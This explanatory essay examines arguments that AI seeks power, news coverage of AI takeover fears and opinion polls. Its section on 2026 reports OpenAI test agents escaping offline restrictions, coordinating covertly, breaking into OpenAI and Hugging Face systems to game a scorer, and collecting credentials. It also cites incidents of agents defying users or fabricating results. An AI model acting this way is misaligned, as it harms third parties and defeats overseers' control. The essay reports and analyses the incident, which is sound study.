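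Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that machines will tend to avoid being switched off. Alexander Turner and colleagues do this by counting possible sets of values. In a much simplified version of their argument, a machine can either shut down or go on to one of three other outcomes. If we know nothing about its values, each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be its favourite, so it will prefer to stay on in three cases out of four. With 99 other outcomes, this rises to 99 cases out of 100.

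Thorstad replies that we can reverse the result by splitting shutdown into a thousand harmless states, in which the machine counts sheep in different ways. The same method then implies that most machines would count sheep forever. He also doubts that the number of bad options matters much for an agent that has learned its values. He could harm an old lady at a crossing in many ways and help her across in only a few, but this doesn't make him likely to harm her.

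Tarsney defends part of the original idea. Using a more general model, he concludes that there is "at least an element of truth" in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but that the claim may not predict much. Often we can't tell which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing its goals. A ship and a laboratory, for instance, make different things possible. The prediction works better when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, because that would help with almost any goal. The argument is therefore strongest for the all-powerful machines in the films and weaker for less powerful ones. Tarsney says he isn't sure how much weight to give the wider case for catastrophe.

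Other sceptics doubt that intelligence could bring such power. Yampolskiy quotes a 2009 panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, whose experts were sceptical of both an intelligence explosion and a large-scale loss of control. They attributed the "radical views" to futurists and science-fiction authors. Russell's cancer machine is a reason one might agree with them. A fast computer could perhaps read every medical paper in hours, but to give eight billion people tumours within weeks it would need factories and deliveries, and other people would have to fail to notice.

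The usual reply is that the gains needn't be unlimited. Eden quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who says a tiny advantage in problem-solving and coordination put humans far ahead of other apes. That is some evidence that small differences can matter enormously, but humans took many thousands of years to turn that advantage into cities and weapons. The sceptics therefore have a stronger case against a takeover within weeks than against one ever happening. Yampolskiy compares some sceptics to people who deny climate change. This is unfair to those who doubt only the danger from superintelligence, since he admits that the evidence for that danger is weaker and that nobody can test systems that don't exist.

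### What AI agents did in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software. The agents in many of these tests were supposed to work alone and without the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), without any human telling them to, they got around both restrictions, left each other messages on an improvised board, and broke into computers belonging to OpenAI and to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

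Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then spent a total of six days at OpenAI. Their report is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) writes that about 1,200 agents used the board and 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The investigators relied on records that OpenAI gave them, nearly all from one week, and did not check the company's account.

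The agents' motive was small. OpenAI says that they were trying to cheat on the test. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from those 198. Most of the agents had found their answers by cheating, but had read that the scorer might reject answers obtained that way. Greenblatt found that agents most often joined the attack to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could trick it or tamper with it. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't include that check, so the break-in didn't improve their scores.

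Fortune (2026) reported in July that the AI didn't know it was hacking, and quoted a Hugging Face employee who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The second claim has held up better than the first. In August OpenAI published extracts from the reasoning the models wrote as they worked. One agent wrote that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and could be risky, but added that it still had a goal to reach. Another waited until a fellow agent posted "GO".

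These extracts weaken the reassurance that Thorstad drew from his conversation with GPT-4o, because they show that a model can state the right objection and then go ahead anyway. But some agents refused to take part, and one called the attack "clearly unethical". OpenAI also found that a model's tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that ordinary ChatGPT users get. If the company's measurement of its own product is right, it supports Thorstad's view that other influences can outweigh the pursuit of a goal, and Omohundro's view that designers have to build those influences in.

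Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and collected passwords and access that might be useful to the group. This looks like Omohundro's drive for resources, but the records also fit a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI found that complicated cheating had become more common while it was training the main model involved, and that the training had rewarded it, so the agents may have been repeating a habit that had worked before.

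The agents didn't put their own survival first. Greenblatt describes "sacrificial" agents that ended their own runs so that the others could learn about the scorer. Bostrom anticipated something like this in 2012, writing that software able to copy itself might place little value on preserving any particular copy. Skynet is a poor illustration of this behavior because it is a single system with one life.

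The incident shares several elements with the films. Machines escaped confinement and contacted one another without permission, as Colossus and Guardian do, and they attacked a target that nobody had chosen for them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the machines' makers also missed the early signs. OpenAI acknowledges that one of its teams had noticed the messages and the internet access in late May. But the agents had no bodies, expressed no hatred in the published extracts and weren't trying to rule anyone. On 19 July a security alert led OpenAI to begin stopping the test runs. OpenAI calls the episode a "warning shot", which reasonably describes lost control over a test, though a takeover would require far more.

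The Decoder reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents built by large AI companies went against what their users wanted, escaped from a test or made up results. Calculating a rate would require knowing how many tasks such agents carried out.

### "It's only a film" and "the films foresaw it"

Each detail a film adds makes its story less probable, but doesn't make the underlying danger less probable. People who dismiss the danger often argue that it is absurd because it is the plot of a film. Eden complains that critics attack film plots and then attribute them to researchers who have explicitly rejected them. Suppose there were a one in ten chance that people lose control of a powerful AI system. If they did, suppose there were a one in ten chance that the system hated people, then a one in ten chance that a hateful system would build humanoid robots, and then a one in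 ten chance that the robots would fight a long war. The film's whole story would have a one in 10,000 chance of happening, but the chance of losing control would still be one in ten.

Saying that the films foresaw an event like the Hugging Face break-in would be the opposite mistake. Writers have imagined machines going wrong in so many ways that some story will resemble almost any accident. One also has to count what the stories got wrong, such as Skynet becoming self-aware in August 1997 and workers being grown in vats. Even the resemblance to *Colossus* is partly superficial, since its two computers go on to rule the world, whereas OpenAI's agents were sharing tips on how to pass an exam. To count as foresight, a story would have to get the reasons right as well as the events, and a writer who chose the events for their drama had little reason to try.

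Yampolskiy says that anyone who has seen *The Terminator* seems to feel expert enough to join the discussion, and he adds that this happens on both sides.

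## How the news has pictured AI

Some journalists used *The Terminator* to explain Stephen Hawking's warnings. His own words survive from two of the interviews that made headlines, so anyone can check what reporters changed.

### Hawking in print, 2001 and 2014

In September 2001 the British newspaper The Observer reported Hawking's interview with the German magazine *Focus*. Paton Walsh (2001), in *Alter our DNA or robots will take over, warns Hawking*, quoted him as saying that "computers double their performance every month". Twelve days later Angelica published the text that Hawking had supplied, in which the doubling takes 18 months. A computer would take 18 years to become 4,096 times as fast at Hawking's rate, compared with one year at The Observer's.

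The article also reversed the priorities in Hawking's advice. The Observer put DNA in the headline and mentioned his urgent recommendation, connecting brains to computers, only later, as something he "also advocated". Sue Mayer of the research group Genewatch told the paper it was naive to think that genetic engineering would keep people ahead of computers. Hawking's own text had given a good reason to agree with her, since it said that genetic change is slow. The headline also made robots part of his warning, though he had not mentioned them. The word came from *Focus*, which had asked him about "robot beings".

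Angelica blamed translation from English into German and back. That could explain the missing "18", but it doesn't so easily explain why Paton Walsh has Hawking recommending genetic modification "if we want biological systems to remain superior to electronic ones". The text Angelica printed contains nothing like it. Perhaps *Focus* took this from another answer, since Hawking had said much the same at the White House in 1998. The paper got the speed and the remedy wrong, but the warning that computers might develop intelligence and take over is in both versions.

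In December 2014, Gulf News' *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence ‘could spell end of human race’* covered Hawking's BBC interview and added a comparison, describing machines overtaking mankind as "a scenario like that envisaged in the Terminator movies". The BBC article doesn't mention the films, although one of its subheadings is "Rise of the robots". Hawking hadn't described a war, an army of machines or a human resistance, but a reader who knows the films would picture all three.

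Gulf News also left out the question about speech software that prompted the remark, and Rollo Carpenter's more hopeful reply. A line under the headline calls Hawking the "world's most brilliant living scientist", while the article says only that he is regarded as one of the most brilliant. But Gulf News seems to have been more careful than the BBC in one respect, because its version of his famous sentence has the words "I think" before the prediction, which the BBC's version lacks.

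In *From Skynet to Siri*, a master's thesis on AI in the media, Obozintsev (2018) goes further, arguing that news stories misrepresented Hawking, Elon Musk and Bill Gates in ways that could alarm people. Her evidence is that Musk denied wanting to stop AI development, and that all three signed an open letter supporting research to make AI beneficial. This shows that they also saw benefits, which reporters often left out, but not that their warnings were milder than the headlines. In Hawking's case, the most alarming words of 2014 were his own.

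### What three decades of articles contain

To learn what ordinary coverage is like, researchers have to decide in advance what to look for and count how often it appears in a large set of articles, because two reports chosen for their faults can't show what is typical.

*Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016) examined how the *New York Times* covered AI from 1986 to 2016. It used over 8,000 paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", taken from more than three million articles. Three paid online workers read each paragraph, rated it on a five-point scale from pessimistic to optimistic, and ticked any hopes and concerns it expressed. Overall, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by roughly two or three to one. The pessimistic articles weren't necessarily frightening, since one from 1988 might only report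 that AI companies were failing to keep their promises.

One of the concerns Fast and Horvitz measured was losing control of AI, which they explained by referring to films, as "Skynet or 'Ex Machina' scenarios". They found only 231 mentions of it in thirty years, but as a share of AI articles it had more than tripled since the 1980s.

Those 231 mentions may include errors, because a single worker's tick was enough for a paragraph to count. Fast and Horvitz tested this rule on a different concern, military uses of AI, and found that about a fifth of the ticked paragraphs didn't express it. Requiring two ticks removed the errors but missed 41 percent of the genuine cases. The increase is probably still real, because mistaken ticks could produce it only if workers had made them more often with recent articles. A program trained on the *Times* paragraphs found a similar rise in posts on Reddit,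 an online forum, between 2010 and 2015. That is slight evidence that the concern was spreading beyond one newspaper, though people who post about AI on Reddit are hardly typical of the public.

For *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers*, Chuan, Tsai and Cho (2019) had trained coders read 399 full articles published in five newspapers between 2009 and 2018. They found at least one benefit of AI in 52.9 percent of the articles and at least one risk in 47.6 percent. That gap is much narrower than two or three to one, but the two results don't conflict, because an article that mentions a risk can still be optimistic. The most common risks were also mundane: the technology's shortcomings, lost jobs and threats to privacy. Threats were the main topic of 34 articles and science fiction of 15. Seven of those 15 discussed only risks, about twice as many as expected by chance, but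 still a small number for almost ten years of coverage. Well over half of the articles available for the sample came from the *New York Times*, so the study is only partly independent of Fast and Horvitz's.

Obozintsev's own count was much smaller, covering 64 stories from three newspapers and a cable news network. Most were positive. The two most common frames were "social progress", in which AI improves life, and its opposite, "Pandora's box", in which a technology gets out of control and precaution is needed. The sample is too small for the exact proportions to mean much, but the finding suggests how coverage that was mostly positive could also make the idea of runaway machines familiar.

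A fourth study, *Contending Frames* (Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues, 2021), found that dangerous machines appeared far less often. It searched 125,567 American articles from 2012 to 2020 that mentioned AI and found 480 uses of a "killer robots" frame, or fewer than four per thousand articles. The frame's share peaked in 2015, when campaigners against autonomous weapons were especially active. By 2020 it was the rarest of the four frames in the study, and articles about international competition in AI were far more common.

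Imbrie and colleagues searched by computer for phrases such as "autonomous weapons", "threat to humanity" and "existential risk". Neither "Terminator" nor "Skynet" is among the phrases they list, so the search could have missed an article that compared a chatbot to either, but it would count a sober article about the laws of war. Their collection also includes press releases and stock-market news, which people don't read for pleasure and which make the share of the "killer robots" frame look tiny. In the *New York Times* alone, "killer robots" was the most frequent of the four frames, with 121 uses compared with 105 for competition, so how much fear people meet in the news evidently depends a good deal on what they read.

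News coverage of AI also varies by country. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compares how often newspapers in different countries report various kinds of AI risk, and finds significant differences for every kind except privacy and security. In South Korea, coverage also varies with a newspaper's politics. A researcher named Chang sorted 584 articles published there after the launch of ChatGPT by whether they stressed "development" or "crisis", and PsyPost's *Media coverage of artificial intelligence split along political lines, study finds* reports clear differences between conservative and progressive papers. The American figures may therefore not hold elsewhere.

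### Why favourable coverage can leave a frightening impression

None of these studies supports the common belief that AI news consists mainly of doom. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021) cites another analysis that looked for a negative slant in AI news and didn't find one. Apprehension could still be a common theme, as it seemed to Obozintsev, who quoted headlines including CNN's "Robots: Our New Overlords".

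Readers can come across more gloomy articles about AI even when the balance of coverage stays the same. Suppose a newspaper runs 20 hopeful and 10 gloomy articles on AI in one year, and 200 hopeful and 100 gloomy ones ten years later. A regular reader now finds a gloomy article about twice a week instead of once every five weeks. Something similar happened at the *New York Times*, where both kinds increased after 2009 and hopeful articles still outnumbered gloomy ones.

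The favourable articles are also easier to forget. In Chuan and colleagues' sample, business was the main topic of about 35 percent of articles, and nearly 65 percent cited somebody from a company. Nieman Lab, which reports on journalism, summarises several studies as finding that AI coverage is industry-led and generally positive, "even uncritical". A story about a bank buying software to sort its invoices is favourable, but few people will repeat it. Obozintsev cites research showing that stories with high "shareability" tend to amuse, anger or scare people, and that editors increasingly choose stories with this in mind.

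Chuan and colleagues also rated how specifically each article described the risks it raised. Reporters were fairly specific about misuse and lost jobs but vague about threats to human existence. Readers who learn that AI might end humanity, but not how, have to imagine the rest, and most can draw on a film. In a 2016 CBS poll that Kelley and colleagues mention, only 19 percent of respondents had seen none of several AI films such as *The Terminator*.

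People may also give bad news more weight. Obozintsev cites one study that found negative messages more powerful because people trust them more, and another, on nanotechnology, in which hopeful messages sometimes worked almost as well as worrying ones. Nobody in the newspaper studies asked readers what they remembered, so all of this is a plausible explanation, not a finding.

### Robots above the headline

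Emilia Javorsky works for the Future of Life Institute, which drafted the open letter on AI that Hawking signed in 2015. In Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI*, she recalls that in the early days of the institute's campaigning on AI, "every article that came out about our work had a Terminator in it". She considers this misleading because real AI systems have no malevolence. She may be exaggerating, since she is recalling coverage she resented. But her objection is understandable, because the institute wanted to talk about badly chosen goals and the Terminator suggests an evil machine.

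The most careful count of such pictures comes from Germany, though it covers robots in general rather than Terminators specifically. *More than humanoid robots and cyborgs?* (Leidecker-Sandmann, Lüders and colleagues, 2025) examined 818 images printed with articles on AI in six national newspapers and magazines, comparing 2019 with the year after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. Three coders listed the objects in each image, so a picture of a woman beside a robot counted as two objects. People, usually the ones the article was about, made up 44 percent of the objects in 2019 and 45 percent after the launch. Robots fell from 16 percent to 7 percent, while computers rose from 9 percent to 13 percent.

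But the number of robots pictured rose from about 35 in 2019 (16 percent of 219 objects) to 67 in 2023, because the papers published so many more pictures of AI. Almost all of the 67 were humanoid, compared with 80 percent of the earlier ones. A German reader in 2023 was therefore less likely to find a robot above any given article on AI, but could easily have seen more robots over the year.

Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues also checked whether the pictures suited the articles. Only 8 percent of pieces on generative AI, the kind that writes text or makes images, had a picture of a robot. Robots more often illustrated reinforcement learning, a training method that engineers use in robotics, or AI in general. The researchers studied only serious print titles, so their results don't cover tabloids, websites or social media. They recorded whether a robot was present but not whether it looked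 menacing.

Earlier studies disagree about what news pictures of AI usually show. An automated analysis of news articles collected on the website AI Topics found that robots were the most common type of image and became more common between 2015 and 2019. Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues, who report this finding, doubt the quality of the analysis because it doesn't name all its news outlets or explain how the software recognised what was in a picture. A study of news photographs found people in 72 percent of the *New York Times*'s AI images and 85 percent of *China Daily*'s, but the photographs that showed an AI application typically showed a humanoid robot.

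None of this refutes Javorsky. The German study covered AI articles of every kind, most of which had nothing to do with extinction. She was speaking some years earlier about articles on the dangers of AI. An editor has fewer choices when illustrating danger than when a photograph of a company's founder will do.

Editors who choose pictures of robots aren't necessarily trying to frighten people. In the Reuters Institute's *What's wrong with the robots?*, a journalist introducing the Oxford researcher Maggie Mustaklem admits having illustrated articles on AI with eerie robots or mysterious code, and explains that AI is hard to depict except by photographing screens. Mustaklem has compared putting a robot above a story on language models to illustrating an article about apples with a pear. *Generative AI models generate AI hype*, a commentary on such images, cites a British survey in which 25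 percent of people defined AI as robots, and partly blames the media. That may be right, but those people had presumably seen robots in films too, and the survey can't separate the influence of films from that of the media.

### The films in the news of 2026

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, some people started calling 22 July "Skynet Day". WTOP News' *For some, so-called ‘Skynet Day’ came too close to sci-fi* (2026), an Associated Press article, opens by saying that James Cameron did warn us and suggests that his film now looks like a forecast. It later says that Skynet is "not at hand" and that Cameron probably wasn't trying to warn anyone, so someone who read only the opening would get nearly the opposite impression. The article also says that Skynet sends "an army of cyborgs" into the past, but in the 1984 film it sends one.

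In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic. He wrote on X that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Vesti.bg's *ИИ може да унищожи човечеството*, a Bulgarian report credited to the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, introduces his warning with Asimov's stories and the opening of *Terminator 2*, in which killer robots hunt the last humans in 2029. It then says that, if the developers are right, something similar could happen at that time. Much the same text appeared in Romanian, as Adevărul's *De ce se tem experții AI de dispariția omenirii*, and in Turkish, as Ekonomim's *Terminatör senaryosu gerçeğe mi dönüşüyor?*, whose headline asks whether the Terminator scenario is coming true. The similarity suggests that one comparison spread across countries, rather than that three newsrooms thought of it separately.

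The Bulgarian and Romanian versions both note that Coxon didn't explain how AI would kill everyone. CityNews' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026), another Associated Press piece, quotes him admitting that it is "very difficult to convey specific scenarios". The film's flying machines and ruined city took the place of the details he left out. Even the date fits badly, because in Cameron's story the machines attack in 1997 and the humans are winning by 2029.

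CityNews describes a nuclear war, an engineered disease and AI systems with misaligned goals. It cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which concluded that current safeguards prevent AI from causing the use of nuclear weapons. It also reports that many researchers see the danger in people using AI against their enemies. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, dismisses the arguments as "sci-fi" and says they appeal to a childish style of thinking. That label doesn't identify a mistake in the arguments, though he may be right about their appeal.

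Headlines that month were alarming even without reference to a film. AFP's *Doomsday tech* (2026) asks whether AI could "really kill us all", and its summary notes that hundreds of scientists and industry figures signed a statement on extinction risk in 2023. In *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, T. M. Brown (2026) reported for Scripps News that people in the industry think AI could exterminate humanity within the decade. The report used a stock picture described as "AI and human reaching out to one another."

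On American public radio, NPR's *The AI apocalypse feels closer than ever... Hollywood saw it coming* centres on films. It mixes clips from *The Terminator*, *The Matrix*, *Ex Machina* and *2001* with a recording of Coxon, who says that a rogue AI could "utterly dominate us". The presenter, Scott Detrow, treats a screenplay as a kind of evidence when he says that Cameron showed how AI will seize control and kill people if they give it too much power.

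His colleague Geoff Brumfiel, who covers science, got more out of *Ex Machina*. He said that viewers realise at the end that they never knew what the robot was thinking, and that he had felt much the same when he read the strange messages OpenAI's agents left each other. The comparison helps because it is difficult to predict what a system will do when even its makers don't fully understand it. *Life, but not as we know it* (Goode, 2018) defends stories on roughly these grounds. Goode grants that much popular coverage of AI is sensationalist, but argues that the public needs "evocative stories" as a way into such a technical subject. Brumfiel said he didn't know what to make of the warnings, and wasn't sure that the world was heading for *The Terminator* "just yet".

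## What surveys show about fear and about science-fiction viewing

The number of times the news mentions *The Terminator* doesn't show how many people fear AI, or whether those people are the ones who watch such films. Pollsters have measured the fear since at least 2015. Researchers who study science-fiction viewing have mostly asked whether people support AI, which is slightly different from asking whether they fear it.

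### How many people worry, and since when

Between 30 March and 2 April 2015, Monmouth University in New Jersey telephoned 1,005 American adults and asked how worried they were that intelligent machines "could eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race". Sixteen percent were very worried and 28 percent somewhat worried, a total of 44 percent. When Monmouth asked 805 adults the same question in January 2023, 25 percent were very worried and 30 percent somewhat worried, a total of 55 percent. The share who weren't worried at all fell from 27 to 16 percent.

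The 11-point rise between the two polls is probably real. The university gives a margin of error of 3.1 points for the first poll and 5.7 for the second, but only the second includes the extra uncertainty from weighting the answers. Widening the first margin in the same proportion gives about 5 points, and two polls with these margins would rarely differ by more than about 8 points by chance.

The share of people who had heard a lot about recent developments in AI rose from 12 percent in 2015 to 35 percent in 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release. People who had heard a lot were not noticeably more worried than the rest in either year. In 2015, 44 percent of them were worried, compared with 47 percent of people who had heard nothing at all. Differences in education could have masked any fear the news caused. College graduates were more likely to have heard a lot, but only 28 percent of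 them were worried in 2015, compared with 54 percent of people with no more than a high-school education.

In 2023 worry was also more common among people aged 55 and over (61 percent) than among those under 35 (46 percent). In 2015 the gap was only 7 points, and people who relied less on technology in daily life, as older people did, were also more worried. The age gap is therefore weak evidence that *The Terminator* made people worry, even though the older group could have seen it in the cinema.

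Monmouth University also repeated a 1987 question from the firm Cambridge Reports about whether computers with artificial intelligence would do society more good than harm.

| | 1987 | 2015 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More good than harm | 20% | 11% | 9% |
| About equal | 29% | 43% | 46% |
| More harm than good | 39% | 42% | 41% |

The share of people expecting AI to do mostly harm hardly changed in 36 years, a period that included *Terminator 2*, *The Matrix* and most of Hawking's warnings. Fewer people were optimistic, and more chose the middle answer. Between 2015 and 2023, worry about AI threatening humanity's existence rose while these figures stayed the same. People may have come to take the worst outcome more seriously without thinking AI more harmful on balance.

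Concern rose faster in another series of polls, by the Pew Research Center. *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (AI Impacts, 2022), a list of polls updated until January 2024, reports that 37 percent of Americans said in 2021 that the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited. The share was 38 percent in 2022 and 52 percent in 2023. The question measures unease about AI in general, which could be about chatbots in schools, for example.

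All these polls came before the summer of 2026, so they can't show whether the break-in at Hugging Face or Coxon's resignation changed anyone's mind.

### How the wording changes the answer

Polls in 2023 reported widely varying levels of fear about AI. AI Impacts lists polls by YouGov, Reuters/Ipsos, Quinnipiac University and the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for caution about AI. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, ran its own poll in April of that year to test how much such results depend on the question asked.

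| Poll (2023) | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monmouth University, January | 805 | Worry that AI could threaten the human race's existence | 55% very or somewhat worried |
| YouGov, April | 1,000 | Concern that AI could cause human extinction | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
| Rethink Priorities, April | 2,444 | How likely AI is to cause extinction within 50 years | 22% at least moderately likely |
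| Rethink Priorities, April | 2,444 | The same within 10 years | 9% at least moderately likely |
| Reuters/Ipsos, May | 4,415 | Whether AI's uncontrollable effects could risk humankind's future | 61% yes |
| Quinnipiac, May | 1,819 | Whether AI endangers humanity or will benefit it | 54% endangers |
| AI Policy Institute, July | 1,001 voters | Concern about a threat to the human race's existence | 76% at least somewhat concerned |

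Part of the difference comes from the answer choices. The AI Policy Institute let people say they were extremely, very, somewhat or not at all concerned, so three of the four answers counted as concern. Monmouth University offered two worried answers and two unworried ones. If only "extremely" and "very" are counted, the institute's figure falls from 76 percent to 43 percent.

The word "concerned" is also ambiguous. Rethink Priorities points out that respondents could take it to mean that extinction is likely, that it would be terrible if it happened, or that they feel anxious about it. Someone who thinks the chance is one in a million could honestly say they are concerned about the end of humanity. So its researchers asked about likelihood and worry separately, and set a deadline for the extinction. YouGov had asked about likelihood without a deadline, and 44 percent of its respondents called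 extinction by AI very or somewhat likely, but that figure doesn't show how soon they thought it might happen.

Asking for a number doesn't solve the problem. In the polls that AI Impacts lists, the median American in March 2023 put the chance of extinction over the next hundred years at 1 percent. In June the median was 15 percent, even though the question covered a shorter period, up to 2100. The March poll, by Public First, offered six options, of which 1 percent was the third lowest, and people who have never thought about a probability often pick something near the middle of the list.

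Results differ most between questions that ask people whether they agree with a statement and questions that ask them to choose between alternatives. Half of the respondents to a 2017 Morning Consult poll agreed that AI was humanity's greatest existential threat. When Rethink Priorities asked people in 2023 to choose the most likely cause of human extinction, 4 percent chose AI. Opinion could have changed in six years, but the other trends mostly show growing worry, so it is more likely that many people agree with an alarming statement when they aren't offered an alternative such as nuclear war.

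Polls also differ widely on how many people expect AI to do more good than harm. Only 9 percent of Monmouth University's respondents did, compared with 48 percent of Rethink Priorities' respondents three months later. The two polls used different samples and answer options. But Monmouth University had also described AI as computers that "think for themselves", and Rethink Priorities suspects that this made people imagine something hostile with a will of its own. If so, the description was enough to make people think of the machines in films.

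None of these figures measures the true level of fear. Many respondents probably had no opinion on human extinction by AI before they were asked, and Rethink Priorities itself warns that such questions may collect "pseudo-opinions". Readers can still compare answers to the same question over time, or answers about different dangers in the same poll.

### Where extinction ranks among other worries

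In the Rethink Priorities poll, 42 percent of respondents picked nuclear war as the most likely cause of extinction. Climate change, an asteroid and a pandemic (8 percent) also ranked ahead of AI. In the same poll, 72 percent said they worried only a little or not at all in daily life about the negative effects of AI.

People might hide such a fear to avoid seeming unhinged. To check, the researchers asked respondents to guess what percentage of other Americans thought extinction within ten years was at least moderately likely. The average guess was 18 percent, twice the 9 percent who said they thought so themselves. Some people may have kept quiet about their own view, or respondents may have overestimated how frightened others were. The researchers couldn't tell which.

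Extinction also ranks low when people are asked only about risks from AI. In two of the polls that AI Impacts lists, other risks came first. People in Public First's poll rated unemployment the most important of seven risks from advanced AI, and those in a Harvard CAPS/Harris poll were most likely to consider misinformation (79 percent) and massive fraud (75 percent) real, out of five risks. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, people worried most about hackers using AI to get personal data.

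Many people worry about AI even when they rank it below other dangers. In Public First's poll, AI came sixth of seven dangers facing the world over the next 50 years, but 56 percent still said it worried them. Another poll on the list let people rate each concern separately, and 67 percent were concerned about AI becoming uncontrollable, not far behind privacy (74 percent) and jobs (71 percent). When pollsters showed people the 2023 statement that calls for making the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority", 59 percent agreed with it in one poll and 70 percent in another. So a majority thought someone should deal with the danger, though few gave it much thought from day to day.

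Rethink Priorities also found that expecting AI to do more harm than good was more closely associated with worry than expecting extinction was. The researchers suggest that losing a job is easier to picture than extinction. This is some evidence against the idea that films cause the worry, since they have depicted the end of the world for forty years.

### Why no poll can isolate Hawking's effect

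Monmouth University first asked its question four months after Hawking's BBC interview of December 2014, so we can't tell from its polling whether the share was lower than 44 percent, the same or higher before he spoke.

Suppose the university had asked in November 2014 and found 40 percent. The rise of 4 points would have been slightly less than the 4.4 that chance alone can easily produce between two polls of about 1,000 people. A larger sample would solve that problem. The more serious one is that Musk was giving his own warnings and the open letter on AI came out in the same months, so a rise could not have been attributed to Hawking alone. Comparing people who had heard of Hawking's remark with people who hadn't would not isolate its effect either, because the first group would have followed the news more closely and differed in education, which was associated with a large difference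 in worry.

The cause of the later rise to 55 percent is no easier to identify. By January 2023, Hawking had been dead for almost five years and people had started using ChatGPT.

Two surveys come close to measuring the effect of the 2023 statement. Rethink Priorities asked people about their daily worry over AI in April and again in early June, a few days after the statement made headlines around the world. According to AI Impacts, the share who didn't worry at all fell from 27 to 24 percent, a change at the edge of what chance could produce with samples of about 2,400. The share who worried a lot or nearly all the time was 8 percent both times. The question was about AI's negative effects in general, so some people could have come to think extinction more likely without worrying more. Still, if a statement with hundreds of signatures had so little effect on daily worry, it would be surprising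 if one sentence from Hawking had affected it much.

### Britain and eight other countries

In the best-known survey of how people respond to stories about AI, Stephen Cave, Kate Coughlan and Kanta Dihal (2019) presented a sample of the UK public with eight common narratives, which match Cave and Dihal's four hopes and four fears. According to *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025), people found only two of the eight more appealing than worrying. One was the idea that AI will make life easier.

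At least two of the four hopeful narratives must have worried at least as many people as they excited. Dominance, for instance, appeals mainly to people who expect to be in charge. The British respondents were therefore uneasy about more than an uprising. But Cave and his colleagues described the narratives to them, and people who felt concerned when told that AI might become more powerful than humans may not have worried about it before.

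In July 2019, Kelley and colleagues asked 10,005 people in eight countries what feelings or emotions came to mind when they heard the phrase "artificial intelligence". They left the question open to avoid prompting answers, then sorted the responses into groups, with some responses belonging to more than one.

| | Worrying | Exciting | Futuristic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 33% | 14% | 21% |
| Australia | 31% | 17% | 22% |
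| France | 31% | 10% | 20% |
| United States | 30% | 15% | 19% |
| Brazil | 21% | 23% | 34% |
| South Korea | 14% | 6% | 38% |
| Nigeria | 11% | 25% | 19% |
| India | 9% | 36% | 24% |

The "worrying" answers included lost jobs and surveillance as well as machines taking over. The researchers put answers that mentioned Skynet or the Terminator in the "futuristic" group, which they treated as neither positive nor negative. A respondent who wrote only "Skynet" therefore didn't count as worried, so the table may understate fear that comes from films.

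Canadians gave worried answers more than three times as often as Indians. Films alone can't explain the gap, because Hollywood's robots are known in all eight countries surveyed. Part of it comes from who took part. The Indian respondents were 30 years old on average, compared with 44 in Canada, and 70 percent of them were men. The researchers warn that online panels in poorer countries lean towards city dwellers, and that Indian panels are known for giving answers that please. Across all countries, 40 percent of respondents had learned about AI from films or television shows, slightly fewer than had learned about it from social media or television reports. One American linked the fear to fiction, asking whether nobody watched films or read science fiction, because "It ALWAYS ends badly".

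Brauner and colleagues asked 1,110 members of the public and 119 academics who work on AI to rate short scenarios. Each person rated 15 from a set of 71, which included "AI considers humans as a threat". Across the whole set, the experts thought the developments were more likely, less risky and more beneficial than the public did. Experts may be less worried because they know more, or because people who are afraid of AI seldom choose to work on it.

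### Do people who learn about AI from films expect a takeover?

Most people polled about AI have seen a film about it, whether or not they say they are worried. To find out whether the films affect how worried people are, researchers have to compare people who rely on them more with people who rely on them less.

Nader, Toprac and colleagues surveyed 1,222 people in the United States online in the spring of 2020 for *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (2022). From a list of things AI might be able to do, 228 people (19 percent) ticked "take over the world", 624 ticked "replace human jobs" and 87 ticked "feel emotion". At least 141 people therefore ticked "take over the world" but not "feel emotion", although films about machine takeover usually join the two.

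When respondents were also asked where they got their information about AI, 560 named entertainment and 572 named the news. Those who named entertainment were no more likely than others to think that AI could take over the world. They were more likely to think it could take people's jobs or watch them, but so were those who named the news. Respondents could tick as many sources, and as many things AI could do, as they liked. Someone who ticks many boxes in one list will probably tick many in the other, which could produce such links even if films and news had no influence.

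The researchers then compared people who thought entertainment portrayed AI realistically with people who thought it didn't. In the first group, 108 of 455 people (24 percent) thought AI could take over the world, compared with 33 of 175 (19 percent) in the second. The first group was, in the paper's words, "1.3 times more likely" to think so. That figure is an odds ratio, which compares the number of people in each group who said yes for each person who said no.

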